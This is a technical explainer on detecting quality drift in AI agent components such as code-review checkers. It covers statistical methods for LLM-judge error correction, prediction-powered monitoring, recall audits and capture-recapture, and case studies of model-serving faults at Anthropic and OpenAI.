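Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for language models used as judges.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a judge with m = 30% and f = 10% as an example. For a bad checker with a true error rate of 25%, the judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out, so the observed rate is also 25%. For a healthy checker with a true rate of 10%, the observed rate is 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 16%.

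With the limits from the running example, that shift raises the chance that Wald's sequential test condemns a healthy checker from the intended 5% to about 39%. An operator who knows m and f can correct the test by comparing 16% with 25% instead of 10% with 25%. But those rates are harder to tell apart, so condemning a bad checker takes about 89 verdicts on average instead of 26.

### Why the correction is unstable

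The correction divides by 1 − m − f, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Here it is 0.6, so the correction magnifies every chance fluctuation by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. With 20 verdicts from this judge, the correction gives the following estimates.

| Verdicts of "wrong" | Observed error rate | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|
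| 1 of 20 | 5% | −8% |
| 2 of 20 | 10% | 0% |
| 4 of 20 | 20% | 17% |
| 5 of 20 | 25% | 25% |
| 7 of 20 | 35% | 42% |

Each additional "wrong" judgement moves the estimate by eight points, and a month that happens to have few of them produces an impossible negative rate. At an observed rate of 25%, the standard error grows from about 10 points to 16.

That calculation treats m and f as known, but the operator usually has to estimate them from findings whose true status is known. At an observed rate of 25%, the true rate would be 31% if f were 5% instead of 10%, and 18% if f were 15%. Measuring f to within five points takes about 140 findings known to be right, which is more than half a year of verdicts on one checker.

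Measuring m and f once and applying them to all 12 checkers would save effort but could give badly wrong estimates. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models judge the answers that two other models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to exam questions. On mathematics, one judge had similar values of J for the two models, 0.64 and 0.67, but on biology its J was 0.18 for Gemma's answers and 0.53 for Qwen's. In one comparison, using the same judge error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was the worse one.

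A judge could easily be reliable on findings about naming but unreliable on findings about security, so each kind of checker needs its own estimate of m and f. Fiedler recommends reporting J, and how much it differs between the systems compared, before trusting any corrected figure. When J is low, Fiedler advises more caution with all estimates, since switching formulas often won't solve the problem.

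### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach avoids estimating m and f. In prediction-powered inference, a model judges every finding, people judge a random few, and the findings with both verdicts reveal how far off the model is. The estimated error rate is

human rate + λ × (model's rate on unreviewed findings − model's rate on reviewed findings)

The weight λ determines how much the model counts. At λ = 0 the estimate uses human verdicts only.

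Suppose a checker produced 200 findings in four weeks. Experts judged a random 20 and marked 5 of them (25%) wrong. The model marked 8 of the same 20 (40%) and 54 of the other 180 (30%) wrong. With λ = 1, the estimate is 25% + (30% − 40%) = 15%. The model marks too many findings wrong, but this bias raises both of its rates equally on average, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. The remaining difference of 10 percentage points is evidence that the experts' sample happened to contain an unusually high share of wrong findings.

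The estimate is unbiased however poor the model is, provided that the reviewed findings are a random sample and the operator sets λ without using the same data. The quality of the model determines only whether the method saves labels. Let n be the number of reviewed findings, N the number of unreviewed ones, and ρ the correlation between the human and model verdicts on the same findings. With the best λ, the variance of the human-only estimate shrinks by the factor

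1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)

For the 20 reviewed and 180 unreviewed findings in the example, the savings are as follows.

| Correlation between model and human verdicts | 20 human verdicts are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 26 |
| 0.7 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 74 |

A model that agrees only loosely with experts therefore adds almost nothing. High overall agreement isn't enough either, because a good checker makes few errors. The judge with m = 30% and f = 10% classifies 88% of a healthy checker's findings correctly, but most of the findings it rejects are right, and its correlation with the truth is only 0.49.

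The choice of λ matters most for such a judge. The best value is the covariance between human and model verdicts, divided by the product of the variance of the model's verdicts and (1 + n/N). For a healthy checker and this judge, it is about 0.36. With λ = 1, combining 20 human verdicts with the model's would give an estimate only as precise as one from 14 human verdicts alone, which is worse than ignoring the model.

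### Monitoring with a judge and a few human verdicts

In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used this estimate to build an alarm. Like Podkopaev and Ramdas, they compared an anytime-valid lower bound on the current error rate with an upper bound on the baseline, but they calculated both bounds from prediction-powered estimates. The method's limit on false alarms holds however accurate the judge is, as long as λ for each step depends only on earlier data.

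Each time step in the experiments included one case with a true label and 15 that only the judge had labelled. The researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. In one test, they gradually added noise to photographs that a network had to classify. In the other, they gave a small language model questions that became too hard for it.

| Test | Average error rate passed the allowed level at step | Alarm with true labels only | Alarm with the judge added |
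|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 600 | 800 | 760 |
| Questions | 280 | 530 | 500 |

The judge shortened the delay by 20% in the first test and 12% in the second. On the questions, a stronger judge, GPT-4.1, brought the alarm forward to step 450 when the method also adjusted λ as it ran. With the weakest judge and λ fixed at 1, the alarm came at step 528, barely earlier than with true labels alone.

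Each step uses one true label, so even with the best judge, the 170-step delay would last 34 weeks at five verdicts a week. The delay is long partly because the method tracks the average error rate since the start. The method is better suited to monitoring the whole agent with 60 verdicts a week than to monitoring a single checker.

GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* demonstrates the same kind of monitor on simulated conversations, with 100 model judgements and 20 human reviews a week. The alarm threshold was an error rate of 30%. When the true rate stayed at 28% for 50 weeks, the monitor raised no alarm, while computing a new confidence interval each week produced false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50. In a second simulation, the rate began to climb after week 15, and the monitor raised its alarm in week 38, when the true rate had reached about 55%. The monitor was set to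 allow a 30% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter setting would have delayed the alarm further.

### Monitoring without new human verdicts

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses human labels only before deployment. The method trains a second model to predict, from the input alone, how large the first model's error will be. It then uses labelled data to choose a cut-off for "high error" that catches as many bad cases as possible while keeping false flags below a fifth of all flags. After deployment, an anytime-valid test raises an alarm if the share of flagged cases rises too far.

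The error predictor can be inaccurate as long as it separates most bad cases from most good ones. In tests on four datasets with thousands of artificial shifts, Amoukou and colleagues' method caught 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Plugging the predicted errors directly into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test caught 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false. On real differences between US states and years in census data, Amoukou and colleagues' method caught 48% of harmful shifts, with 2% of its alarms false, while the direct method caught 1%.

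The guarantee against false alarms depends on one assumption, that cases the predictor wrongly flags do not become more common after deployment. Suppose the predictor has learned that a checker often fails on old code. If a team starts migrating old code that the checker handles well, the share of flagged cases rises and the method raises a false alarm. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in their experiments, but an operator cannot check the assumption without new labels.

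A more serious limitation for AI components is that the predictor uses only the inputs. In these experiments, the inputs changed while the monitored model stayed the same. If someone replaces the language model a checker runs on and the code it reviews stays the same, the predicted errors won't change, so the method would miss any resulting decline.

### Sending only selected findings to people

A third use of a model is to decide which findings an expert should review. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents SCALE, an extension of Wald's test that chooses, for each item, whether to ask the model, ask a person, or ask the model first and use its answer to decide whether to ask a person too. It weighs the evidence each option is likely to provide against its cost.

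In a simplified version for the running example, the judge, with m = 30% and f = 10%, checks every finding, and an expert reviews only those it rejects. The sum from Wald's test then changes as follows.

| Result | Change in the sum |
|---|---|
| The judge passes the finding and no expert sees it | −0.11 |
| The judge rejects it and the expert agrees | +0.92 |
| The judge rejects it and the expert disagrees | −0.18 |

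Once an expert has given a verdict, the judge's opinion adds nothing, so the last two values are the same as in the original test. The first value is closer to zero than −0.18 because the judge may have missed an error. This scoring also removes the bias that selective review would cause, because findings that no expert sees still count.

Ignoring overshoot, it takes about 39 findings on average to condemn a bad checker. An expert reviews only about ten of them, compared with 26 in the original test. Fewer expert verdicts are needed because a verdict on a finding the judge rejects is more informative than one on a finding it passes. Among the findings this judge rejects, 44% are really wrong if the checker is healthy and 70% if it is bad. Among those it passes, the figures are 4% and 10%.

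In simulations by Ham and colleagues, SCALE cost up to 39% less than using only people or only the model, whichever was cheaper. The saving was greatest when expert review was neither very cheap nor very expensive. The operator must fix the number of items in advance and know the judge's error rates. If those rates are unknown, the operator must first estimate them from a pilot sample reviewed by both the judge and people, and Ham and colleagues add safeguards for the uncertainty in those estimates. For a single checker, the pilot could use more verdicts than the method later saves, so a pilot makes most sense when many similar checkers can share it.

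### When the judge changes

A language model used as a judge can change for the same reasons as the component it monitors. Its supplier may update it, or someone may edit its prompt. The damage this does depends on how the operator uses the judge.

The Rogan-Gladen correction fails as soon as f changes. Suppose an update makes the judge stricter, raising f from 10% to 20%. A healthy checker's observed error rate then rises from 16% to 25%. An operator who still uses the old f calculates a true error rate of 25% and wrongly concludes that the checker has become bad.

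Selective review is more vulnerable to a judge that becomes lenient. In the simplified version above, experts see every finding the judge rejects, so they catch its false rejections, but nobody sees the wrong findings it passes. If m rises from 30% to 60%, the sum tends to fall even for a bad checker. The test then clears a bad checker about three times in four instead of one time in ten.

Prediction-powered estimates are more robust because they use new human verdicts to correct the judge's errors. If the same version of the judge rates the reviewed and the unreviewed findings, any new bias affects both rates and cancels out. The estimate stays unbiased, although λ may no longer be the best choice. The bias no longer cancels if the operator reuses judgements from an older version. In the earlier example, the judge rejected 40% of the reviewed findings and 30% of the others. If a stricter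 version rejects 40% of the others and the operator compares this with the old version's 40% for the reviewed findings, the estimate becomes 25% instead of 15%.

Timing can help an operator tell whether the judge or the component has changed. If the measured error rates of all 12 checkers jump in the same week, the operator should suspect the judge, or a language model that the checkers share. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues used this reasoning when they found eight lasting shifts in the scores of six code-review tools. The shifts came at different times, which is evidence against a change in the shared judge, and five coincided with product updates the vendors had announced.

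A more direct check is to keep a set of findings with expert verdicts and run each new version of the judge on it. An expert then needs to review only the findings where the new version's verdict differs from the previous version's. An old set can't show how the judge handles new kinds of finding, so Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues recommend comparing the judge with fresh expert judgements from time to time, particularly because a judge and the tools it assesses may miss the same problems.

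## Problems the component stops finding

Experts, users and model judges can only assess the findings a component makes, so their reviews can't show that it has degraded by missing problems it used to find.

Suppose a component checks 1,000 items, of which 100 contain a real problem. The table shows its results before and after a change, such as a stricter prompt.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
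| Findings | 80 | 40 |
| Right findings | 72 | 37 |
| Precision | 90% | 92.5% |
| Recall | 72% | 37% |
| Problems among unflagged items | 28 of 920 (3.0%) | 63 of 960 (6.6%) |

The component now finds about half as many problems, yet it has improved by any rule based on precision. Under Google's 2015 rule, its old error rate of 10% would have put it on probation, and its new rate of 7.5% would take it off. More verdicts on its findings would only make the 7.5% estimate more exact.

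A drop in the number of findings can signal lower recall, and tracking it requires no extra reviews. Correct findings fell from 72 to 37 per 1,000 items, so if real problems are as common as before, recall must have roughly halved. But the count would also fall if developers had learned to avoid the problem, as they did with some of Amazon's rules. To tell these explanations apart, operators need evidence about the problems the component missed.

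### How a precision rule changes the whole agent

Suppose 60 of the 100 problems are easy to recognize and 40 are hard. One checker looks for the easy ones, and 48 of its 50 findings are correct. Another looks for the hard ones, and 26 of its 40 findings are correct, an error rate of 35%. Together they have a precision of 82% and a recall of 74%. If the operators remove every checker with an error rate above 25%, they remove the second one, which raises precision to 96% but lowers recall to 48%.

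Probation also encourages lower recall, because the quickest way to bring a checker's error rate below the threshold is to limit it to obvious cases. After several rounds of removal and repair, the agent may consist mostly of checkers for easy problems, the ones human reviewers are most likely to catch without help.

### BitsAI-CR's filter

BitsAI-CR's operators remove rules partly because of low precision. The system also uses a second language model to filter comments before developers see them. Sun and colleagues tested this filter offline on 1,397 code samples, of which 767 broke a rule. The comment counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

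| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 57.0% | 65.6% |
| Recall | 45.5% | 39.8% |
| Right comments | 349 | 305 |
| Wrong comments | 263 | 160 |

The filter removed 103 wrong comments and 44 correct ones, so it helps unless catching a problem is worth more than about 2.3 times the harm of a wrong comment. Whether it helps may differ by category. Recall fell by ten percentage points for code defects, such as logic errors, by two to three points for security and maintainability, and not at all for performance.

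The paper's text and table give different precision figures. The figures above come from the table and show an increase of 8.6 percentage points. The text reports a rise from 54.5% to 67.1%, an increase of 12.6 points. Only the table gives recall.

Sun and colleagues also compared three designs for the filter on another 400 examples. Recall here is the share of correct comments that the filter let through.

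| Filter's output | Precision | Recall | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 63.3% | 77.5% | 1.7 |
| Reasons, then decision | 65.8% | 81.8% | 31.0 |
| Decision, then reasons | 77.1% | 69.0% | 1.7 |

They chose the last design, which had the highest precision and the lowest recall. It blocked 49 more wrong comments than the equally fast decision-only filter, but also 17 more correct ones.

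The researchers favored precision mainly to avoid the ignored comments and lost trust described earlier. This is reasonable, since a tool that developers ignore prevents no bugs. The researchers also say that recall is hard to measure, because finding every issue takes a lot of labor and many defects appear only after long use in production. That explains why there is no recall figure for the deployed system, but it doesn't make missed problems less important.

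User feedback did not identify the missed problems, because users rarely know what a tool failed to report. In a survey of 137 users, 35 suggested improvements, and all 35 suggestions concerned comments users had seen that were wrong, unnecessary, irrelevant or hard to understand.

### Auditing unflagged cases

The most direct remedy is an audit of unflagged cases, in which people review a random sample of items on which the component reported nothing. It works as follows:

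1. Draw the sample at random from the unflagged items.
2. Mix in some flagged items and hide the component's output, so that reviewers don't know which items it passed.
3. Have an expert search each item for the kinds of problem the component should find.
4. Have a second expert confirm each apparent miss.
5. Multiply the share of sampled unflagged items with a confirmed problem by the number of unflagged items. This estimates the number of missed problems.

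After the change in the example, this gives a recall of 37/(37 + 63), or 37%.

The drawback is the number of audits. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives a formula for detecting a rise in a proportion from p₀ to p₁:

N = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise. For a rise from 3.0% to 6.6%, N is about 195. A correction for small counts, which the handbook also describes, raises this to about 223. At five audits a week, 195 audits would take 39 weeks.

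That figure applies only if the operators already know the earlier miss rate. If they have to estimate it too, they need about 456 audits before the change and 456 after it. When the earlier rate is known, Wald's sequential test reduces the average number of audits needed to detect the rise to about 120, with the same error probabilities and ignoring overshoot.

One audit can serve several checkers if an expert searches a random code change for every kind of problem, because the result then counts for every checker that reported nothing on that change. But this search takes much longer than judging one finding, and most checkers look for rarer problems than the component in the example does. If only 10 items in 1,000 contained the relevant problem, detecting the same loss of recall would take about 1,900 audits.

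### Elusion tests in lawsuits

Lawyers have used such audits for years in US civil cases, where each side must hand over relevant documents and software often sorts hundreds of thousands of files into relevant and irrelevant. In an elusion test, reviewers check a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate elusion, the share of all discarded documents that are relevant.

Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, warn against reading low elusion as high recall. In their example, 100,000 of a million documents are relevant, and the software selects 100,000 documents, of which 55,000 are relevant. The 900,000 it leaves out include the other 45,000 relevant documents, so elusion is only 5% even though recall is 55%.

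In another of their examples, about 10,000 of 500,000 documents are relevant. Reviewers check 1,500 discarded documents and find 10 relevant ones, an elusion of 0.67%. The estimated recall is 67%, with a 95% interval from 41% to 83%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the interval is calculated as if the total of 10,000 were exact, but that total also comes from a sample.

A sample with no misses is also weaker evidence than it seems. By the rule of three, if n audits find no misses, the miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If a whole week's 60 verdicts included no misses, the miss rate could still be 5%, and at that rate a component like the one above would miss almost half of the real problems.

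Without an audit, people can badly overestimate how much a search finds. Ahmadia and colleagues recount a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron, in which experienced legal staff searched a document collection by keyword. The staff believed they were finding at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they found only about 20%.

In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, Grossman and Cormack (2021) give two warnings that also apply to agents. The first is that recall multiplies along a chain of filters. If a keyword search finds 70% of the relevant documents, software keeps 80% of those, and human reviewers keep 75% of what remains, overall recall is 42%. An audit of an agent should therefore sample from everything that entered the first step, and count a problem as found only if users saw it. The second is that assessment must be blind, because reviewers who know or can guess the earlier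 decision may repeat it. In their view, samples of 385 or even 2,400 documents give only a coarse estimate of recall, which may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success. Such an estimate is still useful to an operator who mainly worries about a large loss of recall.

Courts don't always require elusion tests. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* (2018) describes a 2018 case in which the court ordered one despite the defendants' objection that it would be too burdensome. In June 2026, however, a judge refused to make LinkedIn disclose elusion estimates for a review that used generative AI. According to Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026), one reason was that the plaintiffs had not shown a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had handed over. The law firm considers the decision right, but it puts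 the plaintiffs in a difficult position because an elusion test is one of the main ways to discover such a deficiency.

### Audits in content moderation

Social media companies face the same problem with posts that break their rules. Facebook (2021) reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems had detected more than 97% before any user reported it, but cautioned that this rate did not measure what the systems missed. To measure that, the company uses prevalence, the share of content views that go to posts that break a rule. Staff estimate it by labelling a sample of the content that people saw (Facebook, 2019).

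Its parent company, Meta, later provided a rare example of an operator switching off imprecise components during an audit. Meta estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals in December 2024 were mistakes. It turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes until it could improve them, and required more confidence before removing a post. Mistakes in the United States fell by half by the end of March, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025).

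Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise partly to people sharing more of it and partly to the effort to reduce mistakes. Bullying content also rose slightly, which Meta attributed to a spike in March, and most other categories hardly changed. The figures suggest that higher precision meant missing more violating content in at least one category, but they aren't enough to work out how much more. Without the audit, Meta would have seen the fall in mistakes but missed these increases.

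Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) now gives both precision, at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, and the prevalence of each type of violation.

Audits need a stable definition of a problem, just as verdicts do. The measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training and new review procedures, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples.

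### Sampling likely misses more often

Random audits mostly turn up items without problems. In Jarmak's example, 2% of items are defective. A typical random sample of 100 contains two defects, so missing one of them changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Operators can find more misses by auditing suspicious items more often, but they then need to correct for this when they calculate the total.

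Suppose a cheap risk score divides the 960 unflagged items in the example into two groups, and reviewers audit 50 from each.

| Group | Items | Audited | Problems found | Items each audit represents | Estimated problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 160 | 50 | 15 | 3.2 | 48 |
| Low risk | 800 | 50 | 1 | 16 | 16 |

The estimate is 64 missed problems, close to the true 63. Without weighting, the 16 problems found in 100 audits would suggest about 154. Here, the 100 audits are about as informative as 165 chosen at random. The gain is limited because a single problem in the low-risk group changes the total by 16. Audits of that group are still needed, because without them the estimate would leave out every problem the risk score fails to recognize.

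Pinterest uses a more flexible version, which Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe. An item's chance of selection is proportional to

views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant gives even items with a very low risk score a chance of being selected. The analysts then weight each result by one over its selection probability. The risk score affects only which items the system samples, so the estimate stays comparable when Pinterest changes its thresholds for removing content.

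Dobi and colleagues also show why false positives matter when problems are rare. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labeler wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content, about half of the apparent violations are false. In the running example, an auditor who wrongly saw a problem in 1% of sound items would raise the measured miss rate from 3.0% to about 4%. Asking a second expert to check each apparent miss prevents most of this error and takes little time, because there are few apparent misses.

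### Planting known problems

Operators can also insert known problems into test items and count how many the component finds. This takes far fewer cases than an audit, because every item contains a problem. Fifteen planted problems are enough to detect a fall in recall from 72% to 37%. If operators raise an alarm when the component finds seven or fewer, the chance of a false alarm is 3% and the chance of catching the fall is 85%. Operators can rerun the set after every edit or model update, because doing so requires no new expert verdicts.

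Planted problems may be easier than real ones or otherwise unlike them. A developer may also tune the component to the test set without improving it elsewhere. Real problems from past work make a better test set, especially if some stay hidden from the people who edit the component.

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, built such a set from human review comments on open-source projects. From 1,313 comments, they turned the suitable ones into tests that fail on the original code and pass once the issue is fixed. They kept only the comments that a coding agent could use to fix the issue, which left 234 issues in 184 code changes. To test a review tool, they gave its comments to the same coding agent and checked whether the revised code passed the tests.

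| Tool | Comments made | Human-raised issues caught |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,336 | 32.1% |
| Devin Review | 1,344 | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 524 | 23.1% |
| Codex | 324 | 20.1% |
| Any of the four | | 41.5% |

The tools did best on functional correctness and robustness (handling unusual inputs). They did poorly on documentation and design, and caught between 7.9% and 27.0% of maintainability issues. The researchers suggest that the weak categories depend on a project's own conventions, which a tool can't easily infer from a single code change. In one case, a reviewer asked for a different way of checking a setting only because the rest of the project did it that way.

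Two of the researchers judged 92 of the tools' comments by hand and found 84% useful. A system that tracked only this figure would rate the tools highly, even though each had missed at least two thirds of the issues people raised.

The low scores partly reflect strict tests. Of the 234 tests, 192 inspect the source code for an expected change without running it. In one case, Claude Code noticed that a text field was too short but received no credit because it suggested a longer limit, while the reviewer wanted no limit. Three of the four tools caught 38% of the issues in the 42 tests that run the code. The benchmark also measures agreement with human reviewers, who miss problems too, so these figures don't measure recall on all the problems in the code.

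### Comparing two independent finders

Capture–recapture, which biologists use to count animals, can estimate how many problems the component missed without searching the items it didn't flag. It needs a second finder that works independently of the component, such as a person who reviews the same items without seeing the component's output.

Suppose that after the change, the component finds 37 real problems and the second finder 54, with 20 in both lists. The component has found 20 of the second finder's 54 problems, or 37%. If the second finder's problems are typical of all real ones, 37% is also the component's recall, and the estimated total is

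37 × 54 / 20 ≈ 100

Experts have to judge only what the two finders reported. The estimate is still rough, because with 54 problems the 95% interval for recall is about 25% to 50%.

The method overestimates the component's recall if both finders tend to notice the same easy problems. If this raised the overlap from 20 to 30, the estimated total would fall to 67 and the component's recall would appear to be 56%. Two AI tools are likely to notice the same problems. If the four tools in the *Code Review Agent Benchmark* had caught issues independently, together they would have caught about 69%. They caught 41.5%, so they missed many of the same issues.

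A human reviewer is therefore a better second finder, but only if they do their review before seeing the component's findings. Reviewers who have already read the findings usually don't repeat them, which reduces the overlap and makes the component's recall look too low. The comments Bugbot uses to learn about missed bugs may have this bias.

With three or more finders, Chao's estimator allows for some problems being harder to find than others. If f₁ problems appear in exactly one list and f₂ in exactly two, at least about f₁²/(2f₂) problems are in none. With 30 problems found once and 15 found twice, the estimate is 30 undiscovered problems. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies the estimator to document searches, where reviewers stop once their estimated recall reaches the target. The method worked well in simulations, but it too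 can underestimate the total if all the finders tend to miss the same problems.

### Learning from escaped bugs

Some missed problems show up later as bugs in production, security reports or customer complaints. Operators can trace each one to the code change that caused it and check whether a component should have caught it. These cases are real and often serious, but there are few of them and they come late.

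Suppose one in ten missed problems causes a visible bug within three months. In the example, the expected number of escaped bugs rises from 2.8 to 6.3 per 1,000 items. Six or more would appear about 7% of the time even if the component had not changed, so the count is weak evidence of a decline, and it takes three months to collect. Escaped bugs are more useful when operators add them to the set of known problems and check whether a repaired component now finds them.

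### A retirement rule that includes recall

Precision, recall and unique findings answer different parts of the retirement decision, and operators can combine them as follows:

1. Monitor the error rate with a sequential test or control chart. An alarm starts an investigation and does not by itself retire the component.
2. Run the known problems after every change. If recall has clearly fallen, repair the component or undo the change, even if precision has improved.
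3. Count the right findings that no other component made on the same items.
4. If repair fails to help, retire the component when its wrong findings do more harm than its unique right findings do good.

The table applies this rule to four invented checkers, with results per 1,000 code changes. One unit of value equals the harm from one wrong finding. A correct finding about style is worth a third of a unit, based on the 25% limit in the running example. A correct finding about a security hole is worth 10 units.

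| Checker | Findings | Error rate | Recall | Unique right findings | Net value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style, stable | 80 | 10% | 72% | 60 | 60/3 − 8 = +12 | Keep |
| Style, recall down from 72% | 40 | 7.5% | 37% | 30 | 30/3 − 3 = +7 | Repair |
| Security | 20 | 40% | 60% | 12 | 120 − 8 = +112 | Keep and try to narrow |
| Style, mostly duplicates | 40 | 5% | 38% | 2 | 2/3 − 2 = −1.3 | Retire |

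A rule based on precision would remove the security checker and rate the duplicate checker best. The decision to keep the security checker also doesn't require a precise estimate of its error rate. Even if 16 of its 20 findings were wrong, the four right ones would be worth more than the harm from the wrong ones, provided no other checker made them. A few verdicts can therefore be enough when a right finding is worth very much or very little.

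Counting unique findings takes little expert time, because operators can compare the checkers' logs automatically and ask experts for verdicts only on findings that appear in a single log. The count doesn't measure any effect that one component has on another. Only a test of marginal contribution, run with the component switched off, can do that. The count also changes with every removal. If two checkers find the same 40 problems, neither has any unique findings, and an operator who retires both at once loses all 40. Operators should therefore retire one component at a time and recount before removing the next.

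## Incident reports: changes in the underlying model

All the components of an agent can get worse at once if the language model they run on changes. Most operators rent that model from a provider, which can also change the servers or surrounding software without telling them. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found an early example in 2023 when they compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The share of its code that ran exactly as delivered had dropped from 52% to 10%, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026). More recent evidence comes from providers' own accounts of faults.

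### Three server faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes faults that overlapped in August and September of that year. On 5 August, the company's servers began sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to machines configured for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how the servers shared their load increased the share of misrouted requests, which peaked at 16% two days later. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong machine. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished deploying the fix by 18 September.

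A second fault began on 25 August, when a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips made some tokens probable that should have been very unlikely. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and syntax errors in code. The fault affected Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, according to a company notice that Willison quotes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025). It affected Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

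The third fault came from new code for choosing the next token. It exposed an error in the compiler, the program that translates code into chip instructions, that sometimes removed the most probable token from the choices. An older workaround had been hiding the error, but engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic undid the change on 4 September for Claude Haiku 3.5 and on 12 September for Opus 3.

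Users noticed the decline first, and Anthropic thanks them in its status record, *Model output quality* (2025), for detailed reports that helped it isolate the faults. The company's own tests were not sensitive enough to catch the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the load change made that day.

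### Three product changes in 2026

In spring 2026, Claude Code changed while its underlying model stayed the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes, which also affected two related products but not software that called the model directly.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default thinking time in Claude Code because long thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the lower setting had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits for most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, but most kept the lower setting. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

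On 26 March, a change meant to save money introduced a bug in Claude Code. It was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour, but it deleted the reasoning at every later turn as well. As a result, the model repeated itself and lost track of why it had made its earlier choices. Human and automated code review, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's staff all failed to catch the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause, and they fixed the bug on 10 April.

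On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the length of Claude's messages. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. Engineers later removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic does not say what share of traffic any of these changes affected. It began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

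### Faults that end before the alarm

The table shows how many verdicts one checker in the running example would have received while each fault lasted, at five a week.

| Fault | Dates | Days | Verdicts on one checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong machines | 5 August–4 September 2025 | 30 | 21 |
| Unlikely tokens made probable | 25 August–2 September 2025 | 8 | 6 |
| Most probable token dropped | 25 August–12 September 2025 | 18 | 13 |
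| Shorter thinking by default | 4 March–7 April 2026 | 34 | 24 |
| Reasoning deleted every turn | 26 March–10 April 2026 | 15 | 11 |
| Limit on message length | 16–20 April 2026 | 4 | 3 |

All six faults ended before the 33 or so verdicts that a CUSUM needs on average to catch a rise from 10% to 25%.

A fault that affects only some requests is even harder to detect. If a fault affects 16% of requests and a checker is wrong on 25% of those, its overall error rate rises only to 12.4%, and the CUSUM would take about 55 weeks to raise an alarm. Some users can get much worse results than this average. In the 2025 routing fault, follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong machine, so the fault could have affected far more than 16% of an unlucky operator's requests.

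The operators can react faster if they add one chart for the whole agent. All 12 checkers together produce 60 verdicts a week, so the chart would get the 33 verdicts it needs in about four days. If every checker's error rate rose only to 15%, it would need about 134 verdicts, or just over two weeks. The chart would give a false alarm about every 11 weeks, which is tolerable if the operators respond by rerunning a set of test cases, which costs little, and don't retire anything.

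### How common such faults are

Incident reports are good evidence of how faults arise and how long they can go unnoticed, but not of how often they happen, because providers rarely publish accounts of faults that nobody complained about or counts of harmless changes. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests after the 2025 faults, but users again noticed the 2026 faults first. The new tests may still have stopped other faults before release, since those would have left no incident to report.

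Counting complaints doesn't solve the problem either. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, describes an investigation at OpenAI after users reported that its coding agent, Codex, had become worse. The company's main product measures showed no decline. A team spent a week on the problem full time and found no single large cause. It did find several small ones:

- Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and the team removed it.
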